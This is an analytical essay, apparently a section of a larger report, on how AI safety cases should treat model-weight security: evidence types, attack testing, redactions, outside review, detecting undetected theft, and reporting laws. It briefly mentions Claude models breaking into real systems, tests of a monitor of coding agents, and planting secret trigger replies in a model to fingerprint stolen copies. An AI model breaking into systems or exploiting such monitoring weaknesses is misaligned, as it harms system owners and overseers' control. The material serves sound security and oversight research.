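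### Reasons to assume it

Judging weight security takes different skills from judging a model. A virologist can judge whether a model's answers would help a novice, but probably not whether an intruder could get from an engineer's laptop to the stored weights. If one document has to cover both questions, each reviewer will be unqualified to assess part of it.

Secrecy is another reason, since a detailed argument that the weights are secure would help a thief find weaknesses. Anthropic redacted its 2025 report partly to withhold information that could help attackers. From the February report, it removed an entire route to harm, a whole appendix and some of its description of two-person approval. Outsiders have to take the missing parts on trust. thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring, but only on the presumption that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

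A developer can also reuse one security case for many models. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both have ASL-3 protection, so separate arguments would mostly repeat the same facts, and staff would have to update every copy when a control changed. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and its February risk report both have a weight security appendix, with the same two headings.

But a security case can't always be reused for a new model, because attackers want some models more than others, and controls that were sufficient for last year's model may not be sufficient for a better one. A mistake in a shared security case also undermines every safety case that cites it.

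### Reasons to argue for it

An argument is sound only if its conclusion follows from its premises and those premises are true. A safety case that assumes nobody can steal the weights is therefore probably unsound, however good its evidence on jailbreaks, because the most capable states probably can steal them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the protection needed to stop those states' top-priority operations.

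It may be reasonable to read the assumption of weight security as covering only the attackers who matter, but the developer should then name those attackers and explain why the others don't matter. That is already a large part of arguing for the premise. A developer who only assumes security can easily skip this step, because a broad assumption is as easy to write as a narrow one, whereas a developer who has to provide evidence soon finds out which attackers it covers.

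Reviewers also tend to examine what a case argues for, so a false assumption can go unnoticed for a long time. One example, involving a different premise, is the eleven-month gap in classifiers on contractor traffic that The Next Web described. In May 2025, when the gap began, Anthropic said it would keep checking whether it could still provide its classifiers wherever its models were in use. The February risk report, published during the gap, described regular tests that sent identical prompts to Anthropic's own service and two cloud platforms to confirm that each blocked the same content. Those tests did not cover the contractor platforms. This premise was false for eleven months despite being monitored, so an unmonitored premise deserves even less trust.

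The reasons for assuming weight security are weaker than they appear, because none of them requires a developer to leave the premise unsupported. The need for different expertise justifies using different reviewers, secrecy justifies showing the evidence only to people who can keep it confidential, and reuse justifies writing the security argument once and citing it. A developer can publish the sub-claim, its scope and the reviewers' verdict while keeping the details of its defences private.

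### Linking a safety case to a security case

Safety engineers in other industries have faced a similar problem, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases from their perspective. It notes that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them, and cites earlier work that found significant differences between the two. One difference is that a security case has to deal with thieves who look for the weakest point in the argument, rather than with accidental failures such as a worn engine part.

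They also object to splitting a safety case into components, such as one case for the first stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect each other. They are discussing stages of development, but the objection also applies to separating security from safety, because two separate cases can each be correct without anyone checking that they fit together.

Engineers have a standard way to show such a connection. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, which presents arguments as diagrams. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this form. The modular version of the notation includes an "away goal", a claim used in one case and supported in another. The biology case could present its custody claim as an away goal and refer to the security case for support. Safety reviewers would then see the claim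 in the diagram, and the detailed evidence would stay with security staff.

For the link to work, the security case has to provide at least what the safety case needs. Say that the safety case needs protection from a set of attackers J, for a set of files X, over a period T, with a chance of theft of at most q. If the security case supports J′, X′, T′ and q′, then the link holds when

J ⊆ J′, X ⊆ X′, T ⊆ T′ and q′ ≤ q

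The security case has to cover every attacker, file and day that the safety case depends on, and its estimate of the chance of theft has to be low enough for the safety case to hold.

The February risk report has a gap under the first condition. Anthropic claims that theft won't make small teams significantly more dangerous, but the security standard it relies on doesn't cover theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. One of them could publish the weights, and a small team could download them. Anthropic would presumably reply that it would notice a widely available copy and act to shut it down. That is plausible for a website that runs the stolen model, but much less plausible for files that people pass to each other. Anthropic redacted part of its explanation, so the full argument may be better than the public one. The fourth condition is also hard to check,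 because "difficult for most attackers" doesn't give a value for q′.

Feakins and colleagues also fault one AI safety case for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument that connects the two. A list of ten controls offered as evidence of custody has the same weakness. Hourly logins and limits on outbound traffic are good signs, but the developer still has to explain why they would stop an OC3 attacker from taking the files in scope.

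The older field also has practical tools for managing a premise. A hazard log records each possible source of harm, and engineers can use a tracking system to assign actions that reduce the risk. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In the UK, the usual test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so an owner can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer could enter weight theft in the log like any other hazard. Without this continuing management, a safety case can turn into what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny.

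### A model fragment

The custody branch in the biology example might look like this. All details are invented, and the figures build on the example in the previous section.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Top claim | During 2027, the chance that someone uses the model in an attack with a known pathogen is below 0.15%. |
| Sub-claim | The chance that an attacker in scope obtains a file in scope during the period is below 0.3%. |
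| Attackers in scope | OC1 to OC3, including employees, AI agents and cloud providers' staff who have access to the weights. |
| Files in scope | Every file marked "yes" in the inventory, whoever holds it. |
| Period | From 1 October 2026, when the developer saved the first checkpoint with the dangerous ability, to 31 December 2027. |
| Evidence | The current security case and an outside reviewer's verdict on it; attack tests at every site that holds a file in scope; a search for unlisted copies. |
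| Exclusions | Theft by states (OC4 and OC5), for which the top claim allows 0.027%. Other harms, which have their own cases. |
| Withdrawal | The developer withdraws the top claim if it finds credible evidence that someone has obtained a file in scope. |
| Owner | The head of security, who can restrict access to the weights without further approval. |

A custody claim needs to cover the period before the service launches. The first dangerous checkpoint may exist for months before release, and a thief who takes it then could still use it in 2027.

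A safety case that excludes states also has to include an allowance for them in its total risk. The hosted service contributes 0.1%. Theft by an attacker in scope could raise the risk from 0.1% to as much as 6%, so a 0.3% chance of such a theft adds at most 0.3% × 5.9%, or about 0.018%. The allowance for states adds 0.027%, which brings the total to 0.145%, just inside the limit. Without that allowance, the total would be 0.118%, and the model would look safer only because the case left out the risk of theft by states.

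The sub-claim is hard to support. In the earlier example, employees and criminals together had a 1.5% chance of stealing the weights, so a developer with those figures would need better security to make the claim. Otherwise, it could ask for a higher limit or reduce the risk from the hosted service. The fragment is useful partly because it makes the developer's choice explicit.

If the weights are stolen, the developer would have to make a new decision about the service, based on a new safety case, because withdrawing the claim that the weights are secure doesn't recover them. Smaller problems, such as a tester reaching a file in scope or someone finding a copy that isn't in the inventory, should lead to a review before any theft happens.

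### When to argue the premise

Arguing for every premise in this detail would make safety cases unreadable. A reasonable rule is to argue for weight security whenever a plausible security failure would change the decision, and otherwise to record weight security as an assumption.

Anthropic's February report has examples that support each approach. Its less capable models have only baseline ASL-2 protection, and Anthropic believes they would add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to the people it worries about. If that is right, a theft wouldn't change the decision to offer them, and one line about security is enough. For ASL-3 models, the case against misuse relies heavily on classifiers that a thief could avoid, so the safety case needs to argue for weight security.

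The report's section on novel chemical and biological weapons is less clear-cut. Anthropic rated this risk as low because of the model's limited capabilities, which suggests that security could remain an assumption. But the company had removed some training data to reduce dangerous capabilities, and it thought a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning. A developer in this position should test what the model can do after such fine-tuning. The safety case can assume security if the model still lacks the dangerous capabilities, but otherwise the low rating depends on keeping the weights secure.

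The answer also depends on which decision the case supports. By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, the weights already exist, and someone could steal them even without a release. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 3% with the weights in storage and 5% with copies on cloud servers. If the developer would keep the weights either way, release adds two percentage points. If the alternative is to delete the weights or not to train the model, the case has to address the full 5%.

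A safety case written only for release decisions can miss much of the risk. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the decision that matters for that model's weights is whether to train and keep it. Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint that AI safety cases in general concentrate on deployment when they should cover a system from early development until its retirement.

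A developer with numerical estimates of the chance of theft can apply the test more precisely by comparing them with the highest chance its risk limit allows. If even the highest credible estimate is below that maximum, it is probably enough to assume weight security and give the assumption an owner and a review date. If some estimates are above the maximum and others below it, the decision depends on the premise, and the developer should argue for it.

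A developer that wants to launch has an incentive to call a security failure implausible, so it shouldn't be the only one to apply the test. Outside reviewers should also ask whether they would still approve the decision if someone had already stolen the weights. If they wouldn't, they should ask to see the argument that the weights are secure before approving the decision.

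## What evidence can support a claim that the weights are secure

A developer could support a claim that its weights are secure by showing reviewers a list of its defences, an auditor's certificate, or the results of an attack it commissioned. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in how much they prove and which attackers they apply to.

### What each kind of evidence shows

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, using RAND's attacker classes. Both the order and the classes are rough judgements.

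| Evidence | What it can show | Attackers it bears on | Why it doesn't test a top state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | What the developer claims to have done | None on its own | Nobody has tested anything |
| Certificate against a general standard | Ordinary security processes exist and staff follow them | OC1, perhaps OC2 | The standards cover ordinary business risks |
| Incident history | Which failures the developer noticed | OC1 to OC3 | The best attackers may go unnoticed |
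| Configuration audit | Controls are switched on where they should be | OC2 and OC3, including insiders | Auditors look for known weaknesses |
| Attack test | People with stated skills, time and access failed | The class the testers match, usually OC3 at most | No tester has an OC5 attacker's staff or tools |
| Hardware guarantee or formal proof | Some attacks can't work if certain assumptions hold | Up to OC4, and parts of OC5 | A state can attack the assumptions |

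A list of controls helps a reviewer spot omissions, but it doesn't show whether the controls work or cover every copy of the weights.

**Certificates** add an outside check. In its February appendix on weight security, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to "broadly align" its programme with three general standards, SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. Under SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor checks over several months whether a company's controls operate as described. ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 cover how a company manages information security and AI, respectively. None of the three sets a level of protection against a particular class of attacker, so two certified companies could differ widely in how hard their weights are to steal.

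A certificate is also only as reliable as the test behind it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in other industries, describes independent evaluations of the scanning tools used to check compliance with the payment card standard. The evaluations found that some tools missed known vulnerabilities, so some companies received certificates while they still had serious weaknesses.

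In a **configuration audit**, someone checks the actual settings on the machines. Such an audit might have caught the setting that left Anthropic's biological classifiers off for contractors for eleven months, but only if the auditor knew that the contractor platforms existed. An audit of weight security should therefore start from the inventory of files and locations.

#### What a failed attack proves

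An attack test, in which skilled people try to steal the weights, is the most direct evidence. The developer should state how many testers took part, for how long, with what budget and from what starting point. Two people testing a company's public website for a week have far less capability than an OC3 operation.

If testers reach the weights, the claim of security is false, but their failure to do so is much less conclusive. In the invented safety case from the previous section, the chance of theft by attackers in scope had to stay below 0.3%. If the developer expects two serious OC3 attempts in the period, each must have less than a 0.15% chance of success. By the rule of three, testers would have to fail about 2,000 times in a row to show this with 95% confidence. At up to $1 million for each OC3 operation, the tests could cost $2 billion.

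A developer can learn more from fewer tests by testing each stage of a theft separately. Suppose a thief has to break into the network, reach the weight store, and get the file out. Testers attack each stage 30 times and always fail, starting the second and third stages with the access an intruder would already have. The upper limit on the chance of success is then about 10% per stage. If the stages are independent, the limit for the whole theft is roughly 0.1%, or 0.2% for two attempts, which is within the 0.3%.

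Independence is doubtful, though, because an attacker who can pass the first stage is more likely than most to pass the others. The calculation also doesn't work for employees, who start inside the network and face only two stages. For them the limit is about 1% per attempt, which is too high. The developer would need more tests of the inner stages, or a separate argument about its staff.

No test of this kind can represent a top state operation, which might employ 1,000 specialists for years and use methods unknown outside the state. A friendly government's hackers could come closer than a private company, but an intelligence service has good reason not to reveal its best tools in a test.

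#### Incident history

A record of incidents can disprove a claim of security more easily than it can support one. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. A reviewer can learn more from an admission like this than from a clean record, because it gives them something specific to check.

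The record also depends on what the developer notices. The earliest of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems happened in April 2026, and the Office of Rep. Casar complained in its letter that Anthropic took about three months to discover it. Those incidents didn't involve stolen weights, but a developer that takes that long to notice its own models' attacks could also miss a careful theft of weights.

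#### Hardware guarantees and proofs

A hardware limit, such as a low-capacity cable, is equally strong however many people have tried to get past it. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones that no tester has thought of. Such guarantees are therefore the most promising evidence that weights are secure against states.

But such a guarantee assumes that the manufacturer built the chip as designed, that data can leave only through the cable, and that nobody carries a drive out of the building. A capable state would probably try to break one of these assumptions, for example by tampering with the equipment before delivery. A reviewer therefore needs separate evidence for each one, and some of that evidence will be of the weaker kinds.

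### Anthropic's weight-security appendix

Anthropic's two appendices on weight security are mainly lists of controls. The February appendix described ten, and according to ai.rud.is, the August appendix lists the same ten. The right-hand column of the table suggests what a reviewer would still need to find out about each control.

| Control | What a reviewer would still need to know |
|---|---|
| Limits on the rate of outbound data | How long the smallest file in scope would take to leave |
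| A second employee's approval for access to weights | Whether one person or agent could control both accounts |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Whether the rule also covers scripts |
| Hardware keys for logging in | Which accounts don't need one |
| Only approved devices can connect | Who can approve a device |
| Weights stay in approved cloud storage | Whether the rule applies at every cloud host |
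| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Whether any automated accounts are exempt |
| Separation between networks | How far testers got from a less sensitive network |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | What share of trial thefts it detected |
| Privileged operations only from approved network locations | Whether an intruder could work through an approved machine |

The list does suggest a coherent design. A thief with a stolen password would still need a hardware key, an approved device, an approved location and a colleague's approval. These controls should make theft harder for a criminal group. But the public text has no test results, so readers can't tell how much harder.

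Anthropic has published that sort of evidence for a different safeguard, the AI model that monitors its coding agents. In an early pilot test described elsewhere in the February report, the monitor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 attacks in a set from AISI, 98% of 46 from another group of researchers, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack. Readers can use these figures to calculate how often the monitor might fail. At 95% confidence, it could still miss up to 8% of attacks like those in the AISI set and up to 45% of attacks like those in the edited transcripts. Anthropic could give similar figures for weight security by staging thefts of a dummy file.

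#### The stated exclusions

Anthropic limited both appendices to the scope of ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders and states with advanced methods. In February it said that stopping those attackers would take more investment in security than it had yet made. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it added that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible because it had an incentive to claim stronger security. Its statement about competitors is weaker evidence because it presumably can't inspect their systems. However, RAND's 2024 conclusion about defending against states supports that statement.

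The exclusions also limit which safety arguments the appendix can support. For models that help novices make known weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers take precautions against "opportunistic theft". Ten good controls might be enough for that. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, the policy recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by states. The appendix can't support a claim of SL4 because it excludes capable states.

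#### The redacted caveats

In February, Anthropic redacted one note in the appendix, attached to the control on two-person approval. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic redacted more because its security had more gaps or because it had looked harder for them and described them more fully.

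They also can't tell whether the caveats affect the same route to the weights. If the six caveats fell at random among the ten controls, a route that depends on three controls would have a one-in-six chance that all three have caveats. The caveats could all be trivial, such as a short exemption for old equipment, or one of them could make a control useless at a particular site. Without this information, a safety case can't treat the ten controls as independent barriers.

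#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out what security a model should have once it reaches a certain capability, so they aren't evidence that the controls are in place today. Anthropic's appendix describes existing controls but doesn't claim to reach a RAND level.

The companies are also harder to compare because they draw on different standards. Mitch and colleagues note that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft together refer to at least six sources, including SOC 2, NIST's catalogue of controls, guidance from the US National Security Agency and RAND's report on weights. Reviewers could compare companies more easily if each company reported on the same files, attackers and tests.

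### Secrecy and scrutiny

Both a reviewer and a thief would learn a lot from the six redacted caveats. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that principle, a developer with good security could publish its design. But a caveat may describe a flaw that the developer hasn't repaired yet, and publishing that flaw would help attackers immediately.

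AI developers have another reason for secrecy, because models learn from public text and a published weakness in monitoring could reach the model being monitored. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring from the public report to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

Secrecy also protects a developer from embarrassment, and readers can't tell whether details were withheld for that reason or for safety. If the developer alone decides what to redact, its public report supports a claim of security only as far as readers already trust the developer.

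#### Reviewers who see the unredacted text

A developer can show a few outsiders the text it withholds from the public. For a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to METR and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers who can't see the hidden text can then at least learn whether someone independent thinks the developer hid too much.

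A developer could also divide the unredacted text between several reviewers, which makes sense when no single organisation understands both virology and network security. But then it's possible that no reviewer will check whether the security claim covers the attackers that the biological argument depends on. At least one reviewer should read both parts.

Who chooses the reviewers also matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, has had the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. thezvi writes that the Trust didn't request a review of the August report and should request one next time.

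Giving a reviewer confidential files creates another target for thieves. METR itself lost an API key to thieves in March. A developer can reduce this risk by having reviewers read the most sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.

#### Government assessors

Government staff may have security clearances, knowledge of how foreign states attack, and experience testing defences against those attacks. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the US government's penetration testing and personnel vetting programmes. These programmes probably provide the best outside evidence available for claims of security against OC4 and OC5 attackers, even though the government won't use its most secret methods.

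Under this arrangement, a government that wants the weights for itself would learn where the defences are weak. The public would also have to trust an assessor whose reasons may be classified.

#### Public summaries

A developer can publish the scope and result of a test without publishing how the testers worked. For the biology example, an invented summary might read:

> From March to May, eight outside testers tried to copy any file in scope. They started with an ordinary engineer's account and also attacked both cloud hosts. They obtained no files but found two serious flaws, and in June they confirmed that the developer had repaired both.

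A developer could publish roughly which class of attacker a security test represents, which sites it covered and when it happened without giving a thief much help. The testers could then publicly dispute this account if it misrepresented their work. If a serious flaw remained unfixed, the developer could say so and give a repair date without describing the flaw.

### METR's review of the February report

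METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February report shows how outside review can work. METR reviewed the section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR did not assess weight security, so its review is not evidence that the weights are secure.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the argument had significant problems with rigour. This criticism concerns the evidence, so Anthropic's conclusion could still be right. A reviewer of weight security should likewise distinguish between "the weights are not secure" and "the developer has not shown that they are".

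METR's procedure is worth copying. Anthropic shared non-public material for the review, and METR also used some from an earlier one. METR published two versions of its review, one on the report as first received and one on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended reading the first, and both include an appendix on the review process and the differences between the versions. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic first argued, which they couldn't do if the company had quietly corrected the report before any review was published.

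Reading documents wouldn't be enough to assess weight security. A closer precedent is a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring earlier in the year. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. One person working for three weeks is a small effort compared with an OC3 operation, so finding several flaws suggests that a larger team would have found more. A full review of weight security would combine a similar test, aimed at the files in scope, with a published verdict on the argument.

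Anthropic's own ratings show why outsiders should check. In February it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, but ai.rud.is reports that it later revised that rating because of the classifier gap on contractor traffic. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction, but anyone who relied on the rating in the meantime relied on a false premise.

### What other industries have learned about audits

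Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make safety arguments and which arguments are adequate. Other industries have tried similar arrangements for decades.

Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules in fields that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Their clearest finding for a safety case is that companies often fail to follow rules when nobody checks. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care organisations to assess their own protection of patient data. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also vouched for their own security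 until audits in 2019 found problems such as missing multifactor login. Many now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

A regulator needs enough staff to carry out audits. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. A government inspector also found in 2024 that the department's audits were too narrow to properly assess how well organisations protected electronic records. A regulator for frontier AI would have far fewer companies to inspect, but each inspection would need rarer skills.

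The chemical rules were more flexible. They set 18 security objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each high-risk site propose its own measures for officials to review. This approach might suit AI developers, whose systems differ and change quickly. But the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years, and its legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

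Nuclear power operators have to report events that could compromise security, and the regulator focuses its inspections on sites with repeated or serious incidents. An AI regulator could do the same with near misses, such as when a tester or intruder reaches a machine next to the weight store. That would make incident history more useful as evidence, although operators would have to notice the events first.

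Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how secure the regulated companies in these examples were to conclude which approach works best. Their evidence shows whether companies follow rules, but a company can follow weak rules perfectly and still be insecure. Some of the people they interviewed also worried that detailed rules encourage companies to focus on meeting the requirements instead of thinking about security.

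None of the rules the researchers studied was made for AI weights. They propose four approaches for AI, all of which could cover weights: government-enforced standards, authorisation for companies that sell to the government, industry certification, and voluntary cooperation. Only the first explicitly aims to protect against states. It would add inspections and independent government penetration tests, and would burden developers the most. The researchers leave the detailed security controls for later work, so an auditor couldn't yet use any of the four approaches to decide whether a developer's weights are secure.

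Existing disclosure requirements are weaker than a requirement to undergo an audit. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but an accurate description can leave out how well the protection works. A developer could probably comply with a list of controls much like Anthropic's.

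## Theft that nobody notices

Most of the failures covered by a safety case's monitoring show up in the service. If a classifier stops running, the number of blocked requests drops, and if a jailbreak spreads, testers can use it to get past the safeguards. Theft doesn't change the service, because copying a file leaves the original in place. In the biology example, the hosted model gives the same answers after a theft, the classifiers block as much as before, and evading them still takes a novice 160 days. These measurements are all accurate, but the safety case's claim about total risk is now false.

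Some of the developer's measurements may even improve after a theft. If someone who had been probing the hosted service buys access to a stolen copy, they stop sending the service suspicious requests. The developer would see fewer warning signs and might conclude that its bans were working.

### What a period without alarms is worth

A year with no alarms is some evidence that nobody has stolen the weights. How much depends on how likely the developer was to notice a theft. If q is the chance of theft before the year began and d is the chance of detecting a theft that happens, the chance that an undetected theft has taken place is

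q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named. If 1,000 developers each have q = 10% and d = 60%, thieves succeed against 100 of them, and 60 of those find out. Of the 940 that detect no theft, 40 have lost their weights, or about 4.3%. If d is 20%, 80 of 980 have lost them, or about 8.2%. A developer with no means of detection still has a 10% chance of having lost its weights after a year in which it noticed nothing.

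So the developer needs evidence for d. It could stage thefts of a dummy file and count how many its security team catches. If the team catches 6 out of 10, the best estimate of d is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The chance of an undetected theft is then about 7.6% if d is 26% and 1.3% if d is 88%. Staged thefts also test only the routes and skills that the testers try.

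The formula can be rearranged to find how good detection has to be. In the earlier example, the risk limit capped the chance of theft at 2.6%. To bring a 10% prior down to that level after a year with no detected theft, d would have to be at least 76%.

### How long intruders stay hidden

The best general data come from companies that investigate break-ins. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, draws on the firm's investigations during 2025. The median intruder had been in the network for 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving stealthy malware called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days.

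The espionage figure is the better guide to weight theft. Criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal themselves, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Across all cases, victims found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time, and otherwise heard from an outsider or the attacker. A thief who wants to use a model quietly has no reason to tell anyone, and outsiders may see no sign of the theft.

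A 122-day stay is also long enough for the 100-day transfer of a 1-terabyte file in the earlier example.

These figures are biased towards intrusions that somebody found, since Mandiant can't investigate the others. If victims never discover 40% of intrusions, the median for all intrusions is the time by which 83% of the discovered ones were found, which could be far longer than 122 days. The bias also affects the update formula. Suppose 60% of thefts are eventually discovered, half of them within 122 days. Then d is only 30% at 122 days, and a 10% prior falls to 7.2%, rather than the 4.3% it would fall to if d were 60%. The absence of a discovery is therefore weaker evidence against a recent theft than against an older one.

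A developer could discover that an intruder had been inside its systems for a year and still not know whether they took the weights. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same data, warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which may be too short to show how a long intrusion began or how far it reached. Some attackers also erase logs. Others copy virtual disks from the storage layer, which lets them avoid logging in to the machines that defenders watch. Mandiant describes attackers using this method to steal databases of login details, and a thief might be able to copy model weights the same way.

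### Which thieves come to light

Theft is easiest to notice once an employee has published the weights online. A criminal group that sells access has to find customers, and an undercover investigator can pose as one. Selling the files to two or three trusted buyers is harder to detect. A state that runs the model on its own isolated network may leave no outward sign, and the developer might learn of the theft only from an intelligence agency or a defector.

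The table applies invented detection chances to the three thieves from the earlier risk estimate.

| Thief | Chance of theft in the year | Chance of detection | Chance after a year without alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who publishes the weights | 0.5% | 95% | 0.03% |
| Criminal group that sells access | 1% | 60% | 0.4% |
| State that keeps its copy private | 3.5% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Any of these | 5% | | 3.3% |

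The quiet year lowers the total chance of theft by a third, but with the earlier figures for harm it lowers the risk that theft adds by about 70%, from 0.076 to 0.023 percentage points. The added risk falls further because the thieves most likely to lead to a biological attack by a novice are also the most likely to be noticed. The quiet year is much less reassuring about harms that a state might commit itself, such as an attack on a power grid, because the state accounts for 87% of the remaining chance of theft.

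A rival company falls somewhere in between. It might use a stolen model only to produce training data for its own, so customers would never use the stolen copy. Outsiders might notice that the rival's products had improved suddenly, but distillation or good research could also explain that.

### Recognising a stolen model

If a suspicious service appears online, the developer can send it questions and compare the answers with those of its own model. Researchers have built several tests of this kind for a related purpose, checking that a company serves the model it advertises. The tests, which Rinberg and colleagues review, differ mainly in how much help they need from whoever runs the model.

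The most accurate tests need information from whoever is running the suspect model. One test compares each token with a trusted run that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it can distinguish a copy rounded to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. Others examine the model's internal calculations. A thief is unlikely to hand over either the seeds or the calculations.

Purely external tests sample answers from the two services and check whether they could have come from the same distribution. These tests don't need the thief's cooperation, but they show only that the two services behave alike. They also require the distributions to be identical, so if the thief has fine-tuned the model, perhaps to remove its refusals, it could fail to match even though its weights are mostly unchanged.

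A developer can prepare for this by training the model to give a particular harmless reply to a secret, meaningless phrase, called a trigger. If a suspicious service gives that reply to the trigger, it is probably running the stolen weights. A model distilled from ordinary answers is unlikely to have learned the reply, so triggers also help distinguish theft from distillation.

Suppose the developer plants ten triggers, each with a 20% chance of surviving the thief's retraining and a 0.1% chance of matching an unrelated model by accident. The chance that at least one survives is 89%. But if the developer tests 1,000 services and counts a single match as proof, it should expect about ten false accusations. Requiring two matches almost eliminates false accusations but lowers the chance of recognising the stolen model to 62%. The 89% and 62% figures assume that the triggers survive independently,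 which is doubtful because retraining that removes one may well remove the rest.

Triggers have other drawbacks. Employees who know the trigger phrases could reveal them to a thief, who could then block those phrases. A trigger is also the kind of hidden behaviour that safety testers look for, so the developer has to record it securely and make sure it unlocks nothing dangerous.

Watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's text that show where it came from, are less useful here. Many work by changing how the service picks tokens, so a thief who runs the stolen weights with ordinary software produces text without the pattern.

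Identification is much easier if investigators obtain the files. An exact copy has the same hash. If the thief retrained the model by low-rank adaptation and merged the correction into the weights, subtracting the original matrix from the stolen one leaves

W′ − W = BA

which has a rank of at most r, perhaps 16 in a matrix with 10,000 rows. An independently trained model would essentially never differ from the original in such a simple way. Rounding adds noise to the difference, but the two sets of weights would still be unmistakably close.

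These methods work only on a model that the developer can query or inspect. Failing to find a stolen copy online is therefore evidence that nobody has stolen the model to publish or sell it, but almost no evidence that a state hasn't stolen it.

### What a developer can do after a theft

A developer that suspects a theft should first save its logs, before routine deletion or the intruder removes them. It then has to work out which file the intruder copied and review every other model on the same systems, because the intruder may also have taken a checkpoint of the next model or may still be waiting for it. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up, so changing passwords and continuing to work on the same network could expose the next model.

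Whom the developer would warn depends on what the model can do. In the biology example, it would warn health authorities and the companies that make DNA to order, which could screen orders more strictly. If the model had strong hacking skills, it would also warn the maintainers of widely used software. In the hacking case the developer has an advantage, because it still has the model and can use it to look for the same flaws as the thief, then send fixes to the people who need them. The sooner it learns of the theft, the more of this work it can finish before the thief has the copy running.

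Warnings can also do harm, because the thief learns that the developer knows about the theft, and other criminals learn that a copy exists. Investigators may reasonably ask for a short delay, but it leaves the people at risk less time to prepare.

The developer can't recall a stolen copy, switch it off or add new safeguards to it. Hosting companies can take down published files, which slows novices but doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded them. Suspending the developer's own service does little against the thief. If the risk after a theft is 2% a year and the service contributes 0.1 percentage points of it, suspension leaves at least 1.9%. Suspension may still be right, since the argument for offering the service has failed, but the developer should consider whether defenders need the model too.

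The safety case can fail without proof of theft. Suppose that after an investigation there is still a 30% chance that someone took the weights. With the earlier figures, the yearly risk is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2%, or 0.67%, more than four times the 0.15% limit. Saving logs and changing keys take little enough effort to do at the first sign of trouble, and the developer should withdraw the safety case well before it is certain that the weights were stolen.

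In Dean's scenario, the US government learns of China's theft within a month and helps secure the next model, but moving from security level 3 to level 5 still takes about 12 months. An unnoticed theft could not have prompted that effort.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all cover stolen weights, but they differ on which thefts count and how sure the developer has to be.

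| Rules | Which theft counts | Deadline for the first report | Is suspicion enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | One that results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Yes, if the facts support a reasonable belief |
| EU code | Unauthorised access to the weights, or their transfer, from secure storage | Five days after awareness | Unclear |

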